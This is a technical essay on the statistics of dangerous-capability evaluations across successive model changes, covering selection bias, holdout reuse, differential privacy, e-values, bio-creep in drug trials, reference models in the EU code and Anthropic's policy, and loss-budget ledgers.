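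If two tests each miss a capability 10% of the time, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. At ρ = 0.5, this is 5.5%, compared with 1% for independent errors. To estimate ρ, evaluators would need to run both tests on many models known to have the capability and count how often both miss it. With three or more tests, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the tests miss the capability, so evaluators would have to count those cases directly.

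## What if each test is chosen after seeing the last result?

Suppose an evaluator measures the loss from removing each of 50 components, then removes the one with the smallest measured loss. Removing any component actually lowers the score by 1 point, and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point. The smallest of 50 such measurements is on average 2.25 standard errors below the true value, so removing the chosen component appears to raise the score by about 1.25 points. If the evaluator makes ten such picks, each from 50 candidates with fresh noise, and the losses add, the measurements total a gain of 12.5 points although the model has lost 10.

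Each measurement is correct on average, but the evaluator picks the one with the most favorable error. This selection effect grows slowly with the number of candidates and in proportion to the standard error. The table gives the average measured loss of the chosen component when every component's true loss is 1 point.

| Candidates | Standard error of 1 point | Standard error of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
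| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| 50 | −1.2 | −0.1 |
| 1,000 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Part of the apparent advantage is real if the components differ. If the true losses also varied around 1 point with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 50 candidates would appear to raise the score by 2.2 points but actually raise it by about 0.6.

An evaluator looking for the component that holds a hazardous skill has the opposite problem. If removing any one of 50 components truly lowers the score by 1 point, the largest measured loss averages 3.25 points, so one component will seem to matter much more than the rest. In either case, the evaluator can remove the bias by remeasuring the chosen component on questions not used to choose it. After ten removals, a single comparison of the original and final models on unused questions would show the loss of 10 points, give or take sampling error.

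### Reusing the same questions

Hazardous questions are expensive when experts have to write them, so an evaluator may want to reuse the same set many times. The results then influence which tests come next, so the questions are no longer an independent check. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the danger in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), using data that contained no pattern. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Half formed a training set and half a holdout set, meaning data kept back for checking. A simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of the strongest into a classifier. No classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data, but this one scored over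 63% on the holdout set because the analyst had already used that set to choose the attributes.

An evaluator would make the same mistake by screening a model's components on a set of questions, removing all the components that seemed harmless, and testing the resulting model on the same questions. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation and the bootstrap, two standard ways of reusing data, don't solve the problem.

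One proposed method is a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. In an evaluation, it would need a working set of questions that the evaluator can study freely and a locked set that only a program can read. For each new model, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus some random noise, the program returns the score from the working set. If they differ by more, it returns the locked score with noise added and deducts one from a budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops returning scores.

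In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although the accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 points. It still found a good classifier when 20 of the attributes were truly related to the label. But the experiment used less noise than the proof requires. The theorem requires about a million locked questions for ten queries, a budget of one, an error of at most 10 points and a 5% chance of failure.

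*The Generic Holdout* (2018) appears to offer a more flexible alternative to the reusable holdout. It lets a researcher explore one set of data by any method and confirm the resulting hypotheses on another, and it covers a wider class of hypotheses.

### Limiting the feedback

For a short series, restricting what the evaluator sees may be more practical. If each result is only "pass" or "fail", there is one possible first test, at most two possible second tests, at most four possible third tests, and so on. A series of ten has at most 1,023 possible tests, and the union bound can cover all of them, including those the evaluator never runs. Dwork and colleagues use this argument to show that shorter results allow less overfitting.

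The table gives the margin of error for ten tests on the same 400 questions. With 95% confidence, all ten scores are within this margin of the model's score on the full pool the questions came from. The margin is calculated with Hoeffding's inequality, a worst-case limit on sampling error, and assumes that the evaluator drew the questions at random and chooses each test by a fixed rule.

| What the evaluator sees after each test | Possible tests to cover | Margin |
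|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 10 | 8.7 points |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first fail | 10 | 8.7 points |
| Pass or fail, always continuing | 1,023 | 11.5 points |
| The exact score | about 2.7 × 10²³ | 26.8 points |

If the series stops at the first fail, choosing each test after seeing the last result adds nothing to the cumulative error. The series continues only if every earlier result was a pass, so each next test has just one possible history. The same is true of a protocol that ends as soon as a change exceeds its tolerance, provided that the evaluator doesn't see the scores along the way.

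*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies limited feedback to machine-learning competitions, where participants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a leaderboard. Its leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With *k* submissions and *n* test items, the error in the displayed score grows no faster than (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3).

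A leaderboard that reveals every score is much easier to exploit. A participant can submit random answers, keep the submissions that score above chance, and combine them by majority vote. The combined submission's score exceeds chance by an amount that grows with √(*k*/*n*), although it does no better than chance on new items. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies this error by ten but raises the Ladder's limit by only about 26%.

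Such exploitation may be rare in practice. Blum and Hardt reran a real photo-quality competition with 1,785 submissions and found little overfitting in the original results. The Ladder gave nearly the same rankings as the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that people who only check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

The Ladder tracks the best score so far, so an evaluator wouldn't learn the loss from every change. It also depends on participants not pooling feedback from several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Evaluation teams that receive separate feedback and share it could create the same problem.

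### Adding up what the results reveal

Thresholdout gets its guarantee from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics about a database without revealing much about any person in it. In an evaluation, the database is the set of test questions, and the statistics are scores with random noise added. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record and any set of outputs *S*,

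P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ.

ε limits how much one question can affect the probability of any result. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, replacing a question can change that probability by a factor of at most 1.11. δ is a small extra allowance, roughly the chance that the limit fails.

Suppose that an evaluator makes *k* queries, each with the same ε and δ. The basic composition theorem gives a total of *k*ε and *k*δ. The advanced theorem adds a further failure allowance δ′, which makes the total δ equal to *k*δ + δ′, and gives a total ε of

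*k*ε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)).

The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.00001. The last column uses a tighter form of the advanced theorem, from *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022).

| Queries | Basic total ε | Advanced total ε | Tighter advanced total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 25.7 | 20.2 |

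The advanced theorem gives a lower total only from the 29th query on, so the basic theorem is the better choice for ten tests. The advanced theorem's advantage in a long series comes from the random noise. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives an example in which the basic total is exactly right only if the noise in all *k* answers falls on the same side, which has a probability of 2^(−*k*), or about one in a thousand for ten queries. The advanced theorem leaves such rare outcomes out of its total and accounts for them with the extra δ′.

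These guarantees require more noise on a small test. In a 400-question test, one question can change a score by 0.25 points. To hide that change at ε = 0.1, the usual Laplace noise added to every score needs a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. With 10,000 questions, the standard deviation would be only about 0.14 points.

The totals in the table would also be too large to prevent overfitting. In one of the results that Dwork and colleagues use, the total ε can't exceed the allowed error in the score, so an allowed error of 5 points would require a total ε of 0.05 or less.

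### Why these theorems survive adaptive choices

The totals still hold if the evaluator chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers. Suppose that δ = 0 and the answers are *y*₁ to *y*ₖ. The probability of the whole series is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. For two databases that differ in one question, the ratio of the two probabilities is therefore

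[P(*y*₁ | *D*) / P(*y*₁ | *D*′)] × [P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *D*) / P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *D*′)] × ⋯

Each factor is at most e^ε whatever the earlier answers were, so the product of the *k* factors is at most e^(*k*ε). The proof needs each step's guarantee to hold for every possible sequence of earlier answers, but the evaluator can choose each step in any way.

Adaptive choice doesn't make the worst case worse either. Kairouz and colleagues calculated the exact limit for adaptive series and showed that queries fixed in advance can already reach it. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for broader definitions of privacy. Extra information about each query can still tighten the limit, and *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) cites a tighter one for queries that also have a small total variation.

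The error guarantee of an ordinary accuracy test can hold for every fixed set of past results and still fail when the evaluator reuses the questions. A 5% error rate describes how often a random draw of questions would mislead the evaluator if the past results were independent of that draw, but when questions are reused, those results already contain information about them. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee holds for any fixed set of questions, and its probabilities come from fresh noise that the program draws each time.

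After seeing the last answer, an evaluator may also want to choose how much of the privacy budget to use on the next query. This is harder to analyse, because the standard theorems assume that every ε is fixed at the start. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced the privacy filter, which stops the series before the total privacy loss exceeds a preset limit, and the privacy odometer, which needs no preset limit and keeps a running upper bound on the total.

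Whitehouse and colleagues showed that a filter can match the advanced theorem almost exactly. When each query has δ = 0, their filter lets the series continue as long as

√(2 ln(1/δ) × Σε²) + ½Σε² ≤ the preset total ε,

where δ is now the allowance for the whole series and the sums include the next query. With a total of 5.3 and δ = 0.00001, the sum of the squares can reach 1. The evaluator could ask 100 questions at ε = 0.1 or 25 at ε = 0.2, or start with one kind and switch to the other. Odometers are less exact, since *Privacy Odometers and Filters* proves that any valid odometer must sometimes give a slightly looser limit.

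### What an ablation would have to satisfy

Here, all these theorems limit how much the results reveal about the test questions, not how much performance the model loses. If an evaluator removed half of the model's layers and reported the new score with enough added noise, ε would be tiny even though the model might be useless.

For a comparable theorem about performance, each change would have to satisfy

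*M*(*f*) − *M*(*f* after change *k*) ≤ ε*ₖ*

for every model *f* that the earlier changes could have produced. Here ε*ₖ* is a limit in points of score. The cumulative loss would then be at most ε₁ + ⋯ + ε*ₙ*, however the evaluator chose the changes, because the step losses telescope.

A fresh-copy test checks this condition for only one *f*, the original model. In the earlier example of two components that back each other up, the only valid limit for either one is the 55 points lost when it is removed after the other. With ten removable components, the evaluator would need to check each one against all 512 combinations of the other nine, or find a proof that covers them all.

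A limit that grows with the square root of the number of changes would need more. Suppose that, given any past, the next step loss lies between −*c* and *c* and averages at most μ. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard result for such sequences, then limits the total to

*n*μ + *c*√(2*n* ln(1/δ′)),

with a chance of failure of at most δ′. If *c* is 0.2 points, μ is 0.05 points and δ′ is 5%, the limit for 100 changes is 9.9 points, compared with 20 for the simple sum. For ten changes it is 2.05, slightly worse than the sum of 2.0.

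In differential privacy, the program adds the randomness, but it isn't clear where it would come from here. The loss from removing a particular component from a particular model is fixed, so it would be random only if the evaluator chose the component at random. An evaluator who picks components deliberately has to use the sum.

### Checking the results as they come in

Evaluators may also look at the results while a test is still running and stop when the answer seems clear. If they apply an ordinary 5% test at ten evenly spaced points in the data collection, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Drug trials handle this with alpha spending, which divides the allowed error rate among the looks. For ten looks, allowing about 1.06% at each brings the total back to 5%. A Bonferroni correction would allow only 0.5% at each, because it doesn't account for later looks reusing the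 data from earlier ones.

The same approach works for a series of separate tests, even if the evaluator designs each one after seeing the last result, as long as two conditions hold. Each test must keep its stated error rate whatever the earlier results were, which is a reasonable assumption if it uses fresh trials. The error rates must also never add up to more than 5%.

An evaluator who doesn't know how many tests there will be can halve the allowed error rate with each test, starting at 2.5%, so that the sum never reaches 5%. Later tests must therefore be longer. To rule out a success rate of 1%, the model must fail 368 times in a row on the first test and 988 times in a row on the tenth. If the evaluator knew there would be ten tests, they could split the 5% equally and require 528 failures in a row on each.

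### E-values

E-values give evaluators more freedom to stop early or continue testing. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the capability is present, so a large e-value is evidence that it is absent. Because of these limits, an e-value will reach 20 at most 5% of the time if the capability is present, so an e-value of 20 supports a claim of absence with an error rate of at most 5%.

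Suppose that "present" means a success rate of at least 10%. The evaluator starts at 1 and multiplies by 1.1 after each failure and by 0.1 after each success. If the true success rate is *p*, the average multiplier is

0.1*p* + 1.1(1 − *p*) = 1.1 − *p*,

which is at most 1 whenever *p* is at least 10%. After 32 failures in a row, the product passes 20. A test with a fixed number of trials needs 29, so the freedom to look after every trial costs three extra failures. If the model succeeds once, the evaluator can continue, and the product passes 20 after 56 failures and one success. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential test works in a similar way.

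Evaluators can multiply e-values from different tests if each one averages at most 1 whatever the earlier results were. Once the first e-value, *E*₁, is known, its product with the second averages at most *E*₁. Since *E*₁ itself averages at most 1, so does the product. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Evaluators can therefore design each test after seeing the last result and stop at any time.

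Multiplying e-values is not valid if the tests share data. Suppose an e-value is 20 with a probability of 5% and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1. An evaluator who counts the same result twice gets a product of 400 with a probability of 5% and 0 otherwise, so the product averages 20. The evaluator would then calculate an error rate of 1 in 400 when the true rate is still 1 in 20.

Averaging e-values is valid however the tests depend on each other, because if each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so does their average. But averaging gives weaker evidence than multiplying. A claim at the 5% level needs an e-value of at least 20, and two e-values of 5 have a product of 25 but an average of 5.

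The product is also harder to interpret when the model changes between tests. If the evaluator tests ten successive versions, a large product is evidence that at least one of them lacked the capability. It doesn't show which ones, and the final version may still have it. Products are therefore most useful for repeated tests of the same model.

### Certification when the data depend on one another

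*StreamLTT* (Xu and Lu, 2026) extends such guarantees to data that arrive in a stream and depend on what came before. The method identifies which of several operating rules, such as alarm thresholds, are safe to use. For each rule, it averages the chance of an error at each step, given everything known just before that step, over the stream. The differences between the actual errors and these chances average zero given the past, so they tend to cancel even when the errors are dependent.

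For outcomes of 0 or 1, the simpler version of their test gives a p-value of exp(−2*N*(α − *R*)²), where *N* is the number of steps, α is the highest acceptable error rate and *R* is the observed rate, which must be below α. The formula would also work for successes at a hazardous task. If a model succeeds in 12 of 400 dependent trials, the p-value for a 10% threshold is about 2%. If the trials were independent, the p-value would be less than one in 100,000.

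The formula is much weaker for rare successes. Ruling out an average success rate of 1% would take nearly 15,000 failures in a row, compared with 299 for independent trials. The multiplication rule for e-values also allows dependence between trials and needs far fewer of them. However, it rules out only the hypothesis that the success rate is at or above the threshold in every trial, regardless of earlier results. Xu and Lu's test covers a rate that sometimes falls below the threshold, as long as its average is above the threshold.

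Xu and Lu tested their method on 49 combinations of forecasting data and types of error, with a target of at most a 10% chance of approving any unsafe rule. A more precise version, which estimates how much the errors vary, approved an unsafe rule in 9.0% of runs on average. The simpler version is very cautious and did so in only 0.01%. The more precise version is valid only approximately, and only if the variation settles down in a long stream. Both versions certify the average risk over the stream already observed, which may differ from the later risk.

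In *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, Cho and Sun (2026) deal with dependence between repeated attempts at one task. An AI system answers a question, a second system scores the answer, and the first may use this feedback to try again. Human experts judge a sample of the answers that pass. Cho and Sun then use a weighted version of Holm's procedure to decide which combinations of pass mark and number of attempts keep the error rate among released answers below a limit.

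On questions about financial reports, the share of tasks that the system could handle without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as expert judgements accumulated. The error rate among released answers stayed around 1.2%, well below the 5% limit. The guarantee requires different tasks to be independent but allows any dependence between attempts at the same task. When a model learns from its failed attempts at a dangerous-capability test, an evaluator could likewise count each task as one trial, however many attempts it includes.

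Neither method has a published result on dangerous-capability tests. Both require the systems to stay fixed while the evidence accumulates, so they don't cover a series in which the evaluator removes a component between tests.

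## How can a limit on the total be set and kept?

A limit on the total holds only if every version is compared with the same baseline model. Suppose a model scores 30% on a dangerous-capability test with a threshold of 50%, and the developer approves each new version if it scores at most 3 points more than the last. The seventh new version can score 51%, which is over the threshold, even though every version passed its comparison.

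The rule doesn't limit the total because the reference model changes with every release. If the developer compared each version with the original, a second version scoring 36% would already fail. The developer could also allow a larger total increase, such as 15 points above the original, which would keep every version at or below 45% however many there were.

Testing every version fully against the threshold would also solve the problem, but full assessments are expensive. Developers compare models instead because a cheap benchmark can often show whether a new version is stronger than one they have already assessed.

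A fixed reference requires keeping the original model as well as its old score, so that the model can be retested when methods improve. Suppose better prompts and tools raise the original's score from 30% to 38%, and a new version scores 40% with the same methods. The new version has gained 2 points, although comparing it with the old score would show a gain of 10. The retest also shows that the original was 12 points below the 50% threshold, not 20, so the developer has to reduce the total allowance.

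### Bio-creep in drug trials

Drug researchers face a similar problem. When an effective treatment exists, giving trial patients a placebo is often unethical, so researchers compare a new drug with the existing one. A non-inferiority trial aims to show that the new drug isn't worse by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) defines this margin in terms of the drugs' true effects, not the effects observed in a trial. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, American and European regulators expect researchers to use the narrower of two margins. One preserves part of the existing drug's effect, typically at least half, and the other is based on how much loss is clinically acceptable.

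A non-inferiority trial succeeds only if the data rule out a difference larger than a preset margin. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small trial can easily miss a real one. This standard would be hard to meet for AI models. With 1,000 questions per model and scores near 50%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. To show with 95% confidence that a new version is at most 3 points stronger than the reference model, it would have to score about 0.7 points lower. A new version exactly as capable as the reference would pass only 38% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take about 4,800 questions per model.

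Bio-creep occurs when a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials, as Beryl and Vach (2011) explain in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* Suppose that patients on a placebo die at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the first drug. This is a hazard ratio of 1.5, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the drug has no effect. If each new drug keeps half of the previous drug's effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, the ratio falls to 1.22, then 1.11, then 1.05, and the third successor keeps only an eighth of the first drug's effect.

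### How often does creep happen?

Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of 11 trials. The first trial compared a placebo with a drug whose true hazard ratio was 1.5, and the other ten compared new drugs with the current standard. Each trial had 500 patients per group. A new drug was approved if a 95% confidence interval showed that it kept at least half of the standard's effect. In the basic design, an approved drug became the next standard only if its estimated effect was larger than the current standard's.

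They ran 1,000 series for each combination of settings and counted how many led to the approval of an ineffective drug (a true hazard ratio of 1.10 or less) or a harmful one (a ratio below 1). The table gives the highest rates across nine assumptions about the quality of new drugs, for trials that stopped after 100 deaths or other events.

| Conditions | Series approving an ineffective drug | Series approving a harmful drug |
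|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who respond varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| The share who respond falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| The share falls steadily, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the standard's effect | 48% | 36% |

Creep was rare when effects stayed constant. In seven of the nine settings, at most 1.1% of series led to approval of an ineffective drug. The rates were higher in the other two settings, where most new drugs were weak. Larger trials that ran to 500 events cut the worst rate to 1.0%. They helped less when the share of responding patients fell steadily, leaving a worst rate of 10.2%.

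These rates are low partly because the new drugs came from a fixed population and didn't depend on the current standard. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried centring the new drugs' effects slightly below that of the current standard, while the share of responding patients fell. In one setting, the proportion of series that approved an ineffective drug rose from 0% to 23%, even with the correct analysis. A series of model versions is probably closer to this case, because developers often build each version from the last.

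An error at the start can also affect the whole series. In one setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined, the first drug's estimated effect averaged 0.66 on the logarithmic scale in series that later approved an ineffective drug, compared with 0.55 in the others. For dangerous capabilities, the corresponding mistake would be to underestimate the reference model's capabilities.

In *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials*, Odem-Davis and Fleming (2015) reached the less reassuring conclusion that the risk "may be great" even when the standard's effect stays constant. But they counted a drug as harmful if it kept too little of the standard's effect, whereas Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted only drugs that were close to a placebo or worse. How common creep seems therefore depends partly on how much lost effect counts as a failure. Odem-Davis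 and Fleming recommend comparing new drugs with the best available treatment and allowing for error and bias in the estimate of its effect.

Anything that makes two treatments look alike also makes creep more likely. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Refusals can have a similar effect in AI evaluations. If two models each refuse half of the questions and the evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, a true difference of 6 points between their scores can shrink to 3.

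The proposed remedies tie later comparisons to the starting point. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials. For studies of shorter treatments, *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes avoiding creep by testing all the durations in one trial, instead of shortening the treatment a little in each new trial. An evaluator could test the original model and all its successors in one session, with the same questions and prompts.

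### The reference model in the EU code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) reduces a developer's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The comparison concerns one risk at a time, such as help with biological weapons. A model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
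- The model's scores on suitable lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

The developer may ignore "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially increase the risk, but has to leave a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error and missing information. If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators for that risk or give them free access after release.

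A model can't become a reference just by passing a comparison. If it could, developers could chain these minor increases, and the rule might fail in the same way as the 3-point rule. Either the reference model was on the market before the code was published, or the developer has completed a full risk assessment, judged the risk acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer also needs enough information about the reference model and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable.

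A version that relied on the exemptions probably can't serve as the next reference. If its own reference loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the full assessment, which implies that the assessment was incomplete. The code doesn't spell this out, but on this reading the developer would have to compare the third version with the first, not the second.

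A developer can still replace the reference by fully assessing a newer version. But that assessment compares the model's risk with acceptance criteria, which are usually defined levels of capability, and has to include a safety margin. If one of those levels corresponded to 50% in the example, the developer would have to compare the seventh version directly with that level.

The code does use a moving reference in its security rules. A developer is exempt from having to protect a model against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption therefore covers stronger models as downloadable ones improve. This makes some sense, because a thief gains little from stealing a model weaker than one they could download, but it doesn't limit how dangerous an exempt model can be.

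### The reference models in Anthropic's policy

In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to compare a new model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. A new assessment was triggered by a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or by six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out capabilities. If each version had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth version after an assessment would have about five times as much as the assessed model and would trigger a new assessment. Applying the fourfold threshold only between consecutive versions would not trigger one, because each increase would be too small.

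Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has no such numerical trigger. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. It also publishes a separate analysis when it deploys a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Models released without such an analysis are left out of this comparison, so a series of small, unanalysed increases would eventually add up to a difference large enough to require an analysis.

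The reference moves each time Anthropic analyses a new model, but the comparison only determines when the next separate analysis is due. A model isn't judged safe just because it is close enough to an earlier one to fall short of the trigger, since the regular Risk Reports have to cover the absolute risk that remains after safeguards.

Some of the policy's thresholds use a fixed baseline. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can replace experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline suggested in a footnote is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so later improvements in AI don't raise it. Similarly, one test for automated AI research compares the pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace seen without significant help from AI. If progress sped up by 20% a year, its pace would more than double in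 four years, but comparing each year only with the one before would never show a doubling.

The policy also allows Anthropic to justify a decision partly by the risks that other companies' models already pose. This baseline can change as competitors release stronger models. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also has to explain how the comparison affected its assessment.

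### Setting the total

An evaluator who makes a series of changes to a model can track the total loss in a ledger. In the running example, the model starts at 80% and has to stay above the 60% threshold after the changes so that the evaluator can still recognize the capability. Suppose the test now has 1,000 questions.

The distance to the threshold is 20 points, but the evaluator shouldn't allow a true loss that large, because some errors don't shrink when the test gets longer, such as the error from using questions slightly easier than the real task. Setting aside 6 points for these errors, which is a judgement rather than a calculation, leaves 14 points as the largest acceptable true loss.

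The evaluator also has to allow for sampling error in the final comparison with the original. The standard error is at most about 2.2 points, the value for scores near 50%. To be 95% confident that the true loss is no more than 14 points, the evaluator can accept a measured loss of at most

14 − 1.645 × 2.2 ≈ 10.3 points.

Rounded down, that gives a budget of 10 points, or an equal share of 1 point for each of ten changes.

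A model whose true loss equals the 10-point budget would exceed the 10.3-point limit nearly half the time because of sampling error. A model with a true loss of about 7.5 points would pass nine times out of ten.

### Keeping the ledger

In the invented results below, the evaluator uses the same 1,000 questions after every change and saves a copy of each version. Any unused allowance carries over, because the limit applies to the total.

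| Change | Score | Step loss | Loss since the original | Allowed so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | Keep |
| 2 | 79.8% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | Keep |
| 3 | 78.1% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3 | Keep |
| 4 | 77.6% | 0.5 | 2.4 | 4 | Keep |
| 5 | 76.9% | 0.7 | 3.1 | 5 | Keep |
| 6 | 73.2% | 3.7 | 6.8 | 6 | Undo |
| 7 | 76.0% | 0.9 | 4.0 | 7 | Keep |
| 8 | 75.1% | 0.9 | 4.9 | 8 | Keep |
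| 9 | 74.7% | 0.4 | 5.3 | 9 | Keep |
| 10 | 73.4% | 1.3 | 6.6 | 10 | Keep |

Change 3 causes a loss larger than its 1-point share, but the first two changes left enough unused allowance to cover the excess. Change 6 takes the total over the limit, so the evaluator goes back to the version saved after change 5 and measures the step loss of change 7 from there.

The entries aren't precise enough to prove that a change caused a loss of less than 1 point. They show where a large loss may have occurred and which change to undo. The evaluator also used these questions to make decisions, so the ledger's total may look better than it should.

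The final comparison should therefore test both the original model and the final one on 1,000 new questions. If the original scores 79.6% and the final model 71.2%, the measured loss is 8.4 points, which is within the budget but higher than the ledger's 6.6. The 1.8-point gap could be due to chance or to the selection effect. In either case, the decision should be based on the new measurement.

The general score needs its own ledger, and a ledger can also track gains. In the opening example, the original scores 30% and the threshold is 50%, so the distance is again 20 points. With the same reserves, a new version may score up to 40%. Versions that score 33%, 36% and 39% would pass, but one that scored 42% next would fail.

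### Why a direct comparison is more precise

The evaluator could instead measure each step with a separate before-and-after test and add up the ten differences. With 1,000 questions per test and scores near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points and each difference about 2.2. Independent errors add as squares, so the sum of ten differences has a standard error of

√10 × 2.2 ≈ 7.1 points.

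One direct comparison between the original and the final model has a standard error of only 2.2 points.

With separate measurements, the evaluator would have to subtract 1.645 × 7.1, or about 11.6 points, from the 14-point limit, and could accept a measured total of at most 2.4 points. A series that did no damage would exceed that total more than a third of the time. To match the precision of a direct comparison, which takes 2,000 answers, each of the twenty separate tests would need 10,000 questions, or 200,000 answers in total.

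The ledger avoids most of this noise because the errors in its intermediate scores cancel. Using the same questions for both models can reduce the noise further. If 7% of answers change from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, the 4-point loss has a standard error of about 1 point.

Systematic errors grow faster than random ones. If the evaluator dismisses a half-point loss at each of ten steps as negligible, a total loss of 5 points can go unnoticed. A direct comparison with the original shows the full loss.

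### Changing the reference without resetting the budget

Sometimes the evaluator has to replace the reference, for example because the original can't run on new software. The loss already recorded should then carry over to the new reference. If the model has lost 8.4 points against a 10-point limit, only 1.6 points remain for further changes. Resetting the recorded loss to zero would bring back the problem of a moving reference.

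Uncertainty from earlier comparisons also carries over to the new reference. Everson-Stewart and Emerson estimated a new drug's effect relative to a placebo by adding its estimated effect relative to the standard to the standard's estimated effect relative to a placebo. The variances also add, and each comparison contributes about 0.04 with 100 events per trial. If all ten non-inferiority trials produced a new standard, the last drug's estimated effect would have a standard error of about 0.66, larger than the first drug's true effect of 0.41. Ignoring the uncertainty about the standard produced the highest rates in the simulations.

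If the test has to change, the evaluator can run the old and new tests on both the original and the current model while both tests still work. A loss of 8 points on the old test may correspond to 12 on the new one. The evaluator should then derive a new limit on the total from the new test's threshold instead of carrying over the old number.

### When is one final measurement enough?

If the evaluator will use and draw conclusions from only the final model, a single direct comparison with the original is enough to check the total. Recording the loss at each step still helps find the cause if the total is too high. If the evaluator has saved copies of earlier versions, they can also wait to test them until there is a problem.

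Comparing only the final model with the original isn't enough if intermediate models matter. Suppose that change 5 lowers the score by 15 points and change 9 restores them. The final score looks normal, but any verdicts reached between those changes were based on a badly damaged model. Likewise, if users receive all ten versions, the evaluator needs to compare each one with the original.

The number of comparisons grows much faster if users can combine the changes freely, as they might with adapters that switch on and off separately. Ten adapters allow 1,023 combinations, not counting the original model, and testing each combination on 1,000 questions would take more than a million answers. Testing each change alone isn't a safe substitute because the changes can interact.

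The evaluator can't rely on testing only the model with all ten changes, because that model may not have the lowest score. It would if adding a change never raised the score, but some components suppress a skill, and removing one can raise the score. The same problem arises with gains, because the most dangerous combination may include only some of the changes.

Testing a random sample gives only partial assurance. If 299 randomly chosen combinations all stay within the limit, the evaluator can be 95% confident that less than 1% of all combinations exceed it, ignoring sampling error in the scores. As many as ten could still exceed it, and a user looking for a dangerous combination might find one of them.

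Restricting which combinations users can choose is often more practical. If users can apply at most two of the ten changes at once, the developer has to test ten single changes and 45 pairs, for a total of 55 combinations. If the developer offers only four fixed configurations, four tests are enough.

Testing the single claim that every combination is within the limit requires no correction for multiple tests, but approving combinations individually does. With a Bonferroni correction for all 1,023 combinations, the allowance for sampling error rises from 3.7 to about 8.7 points, so the largest acceptable measured loss falls from 10.3 to 5.3 points.
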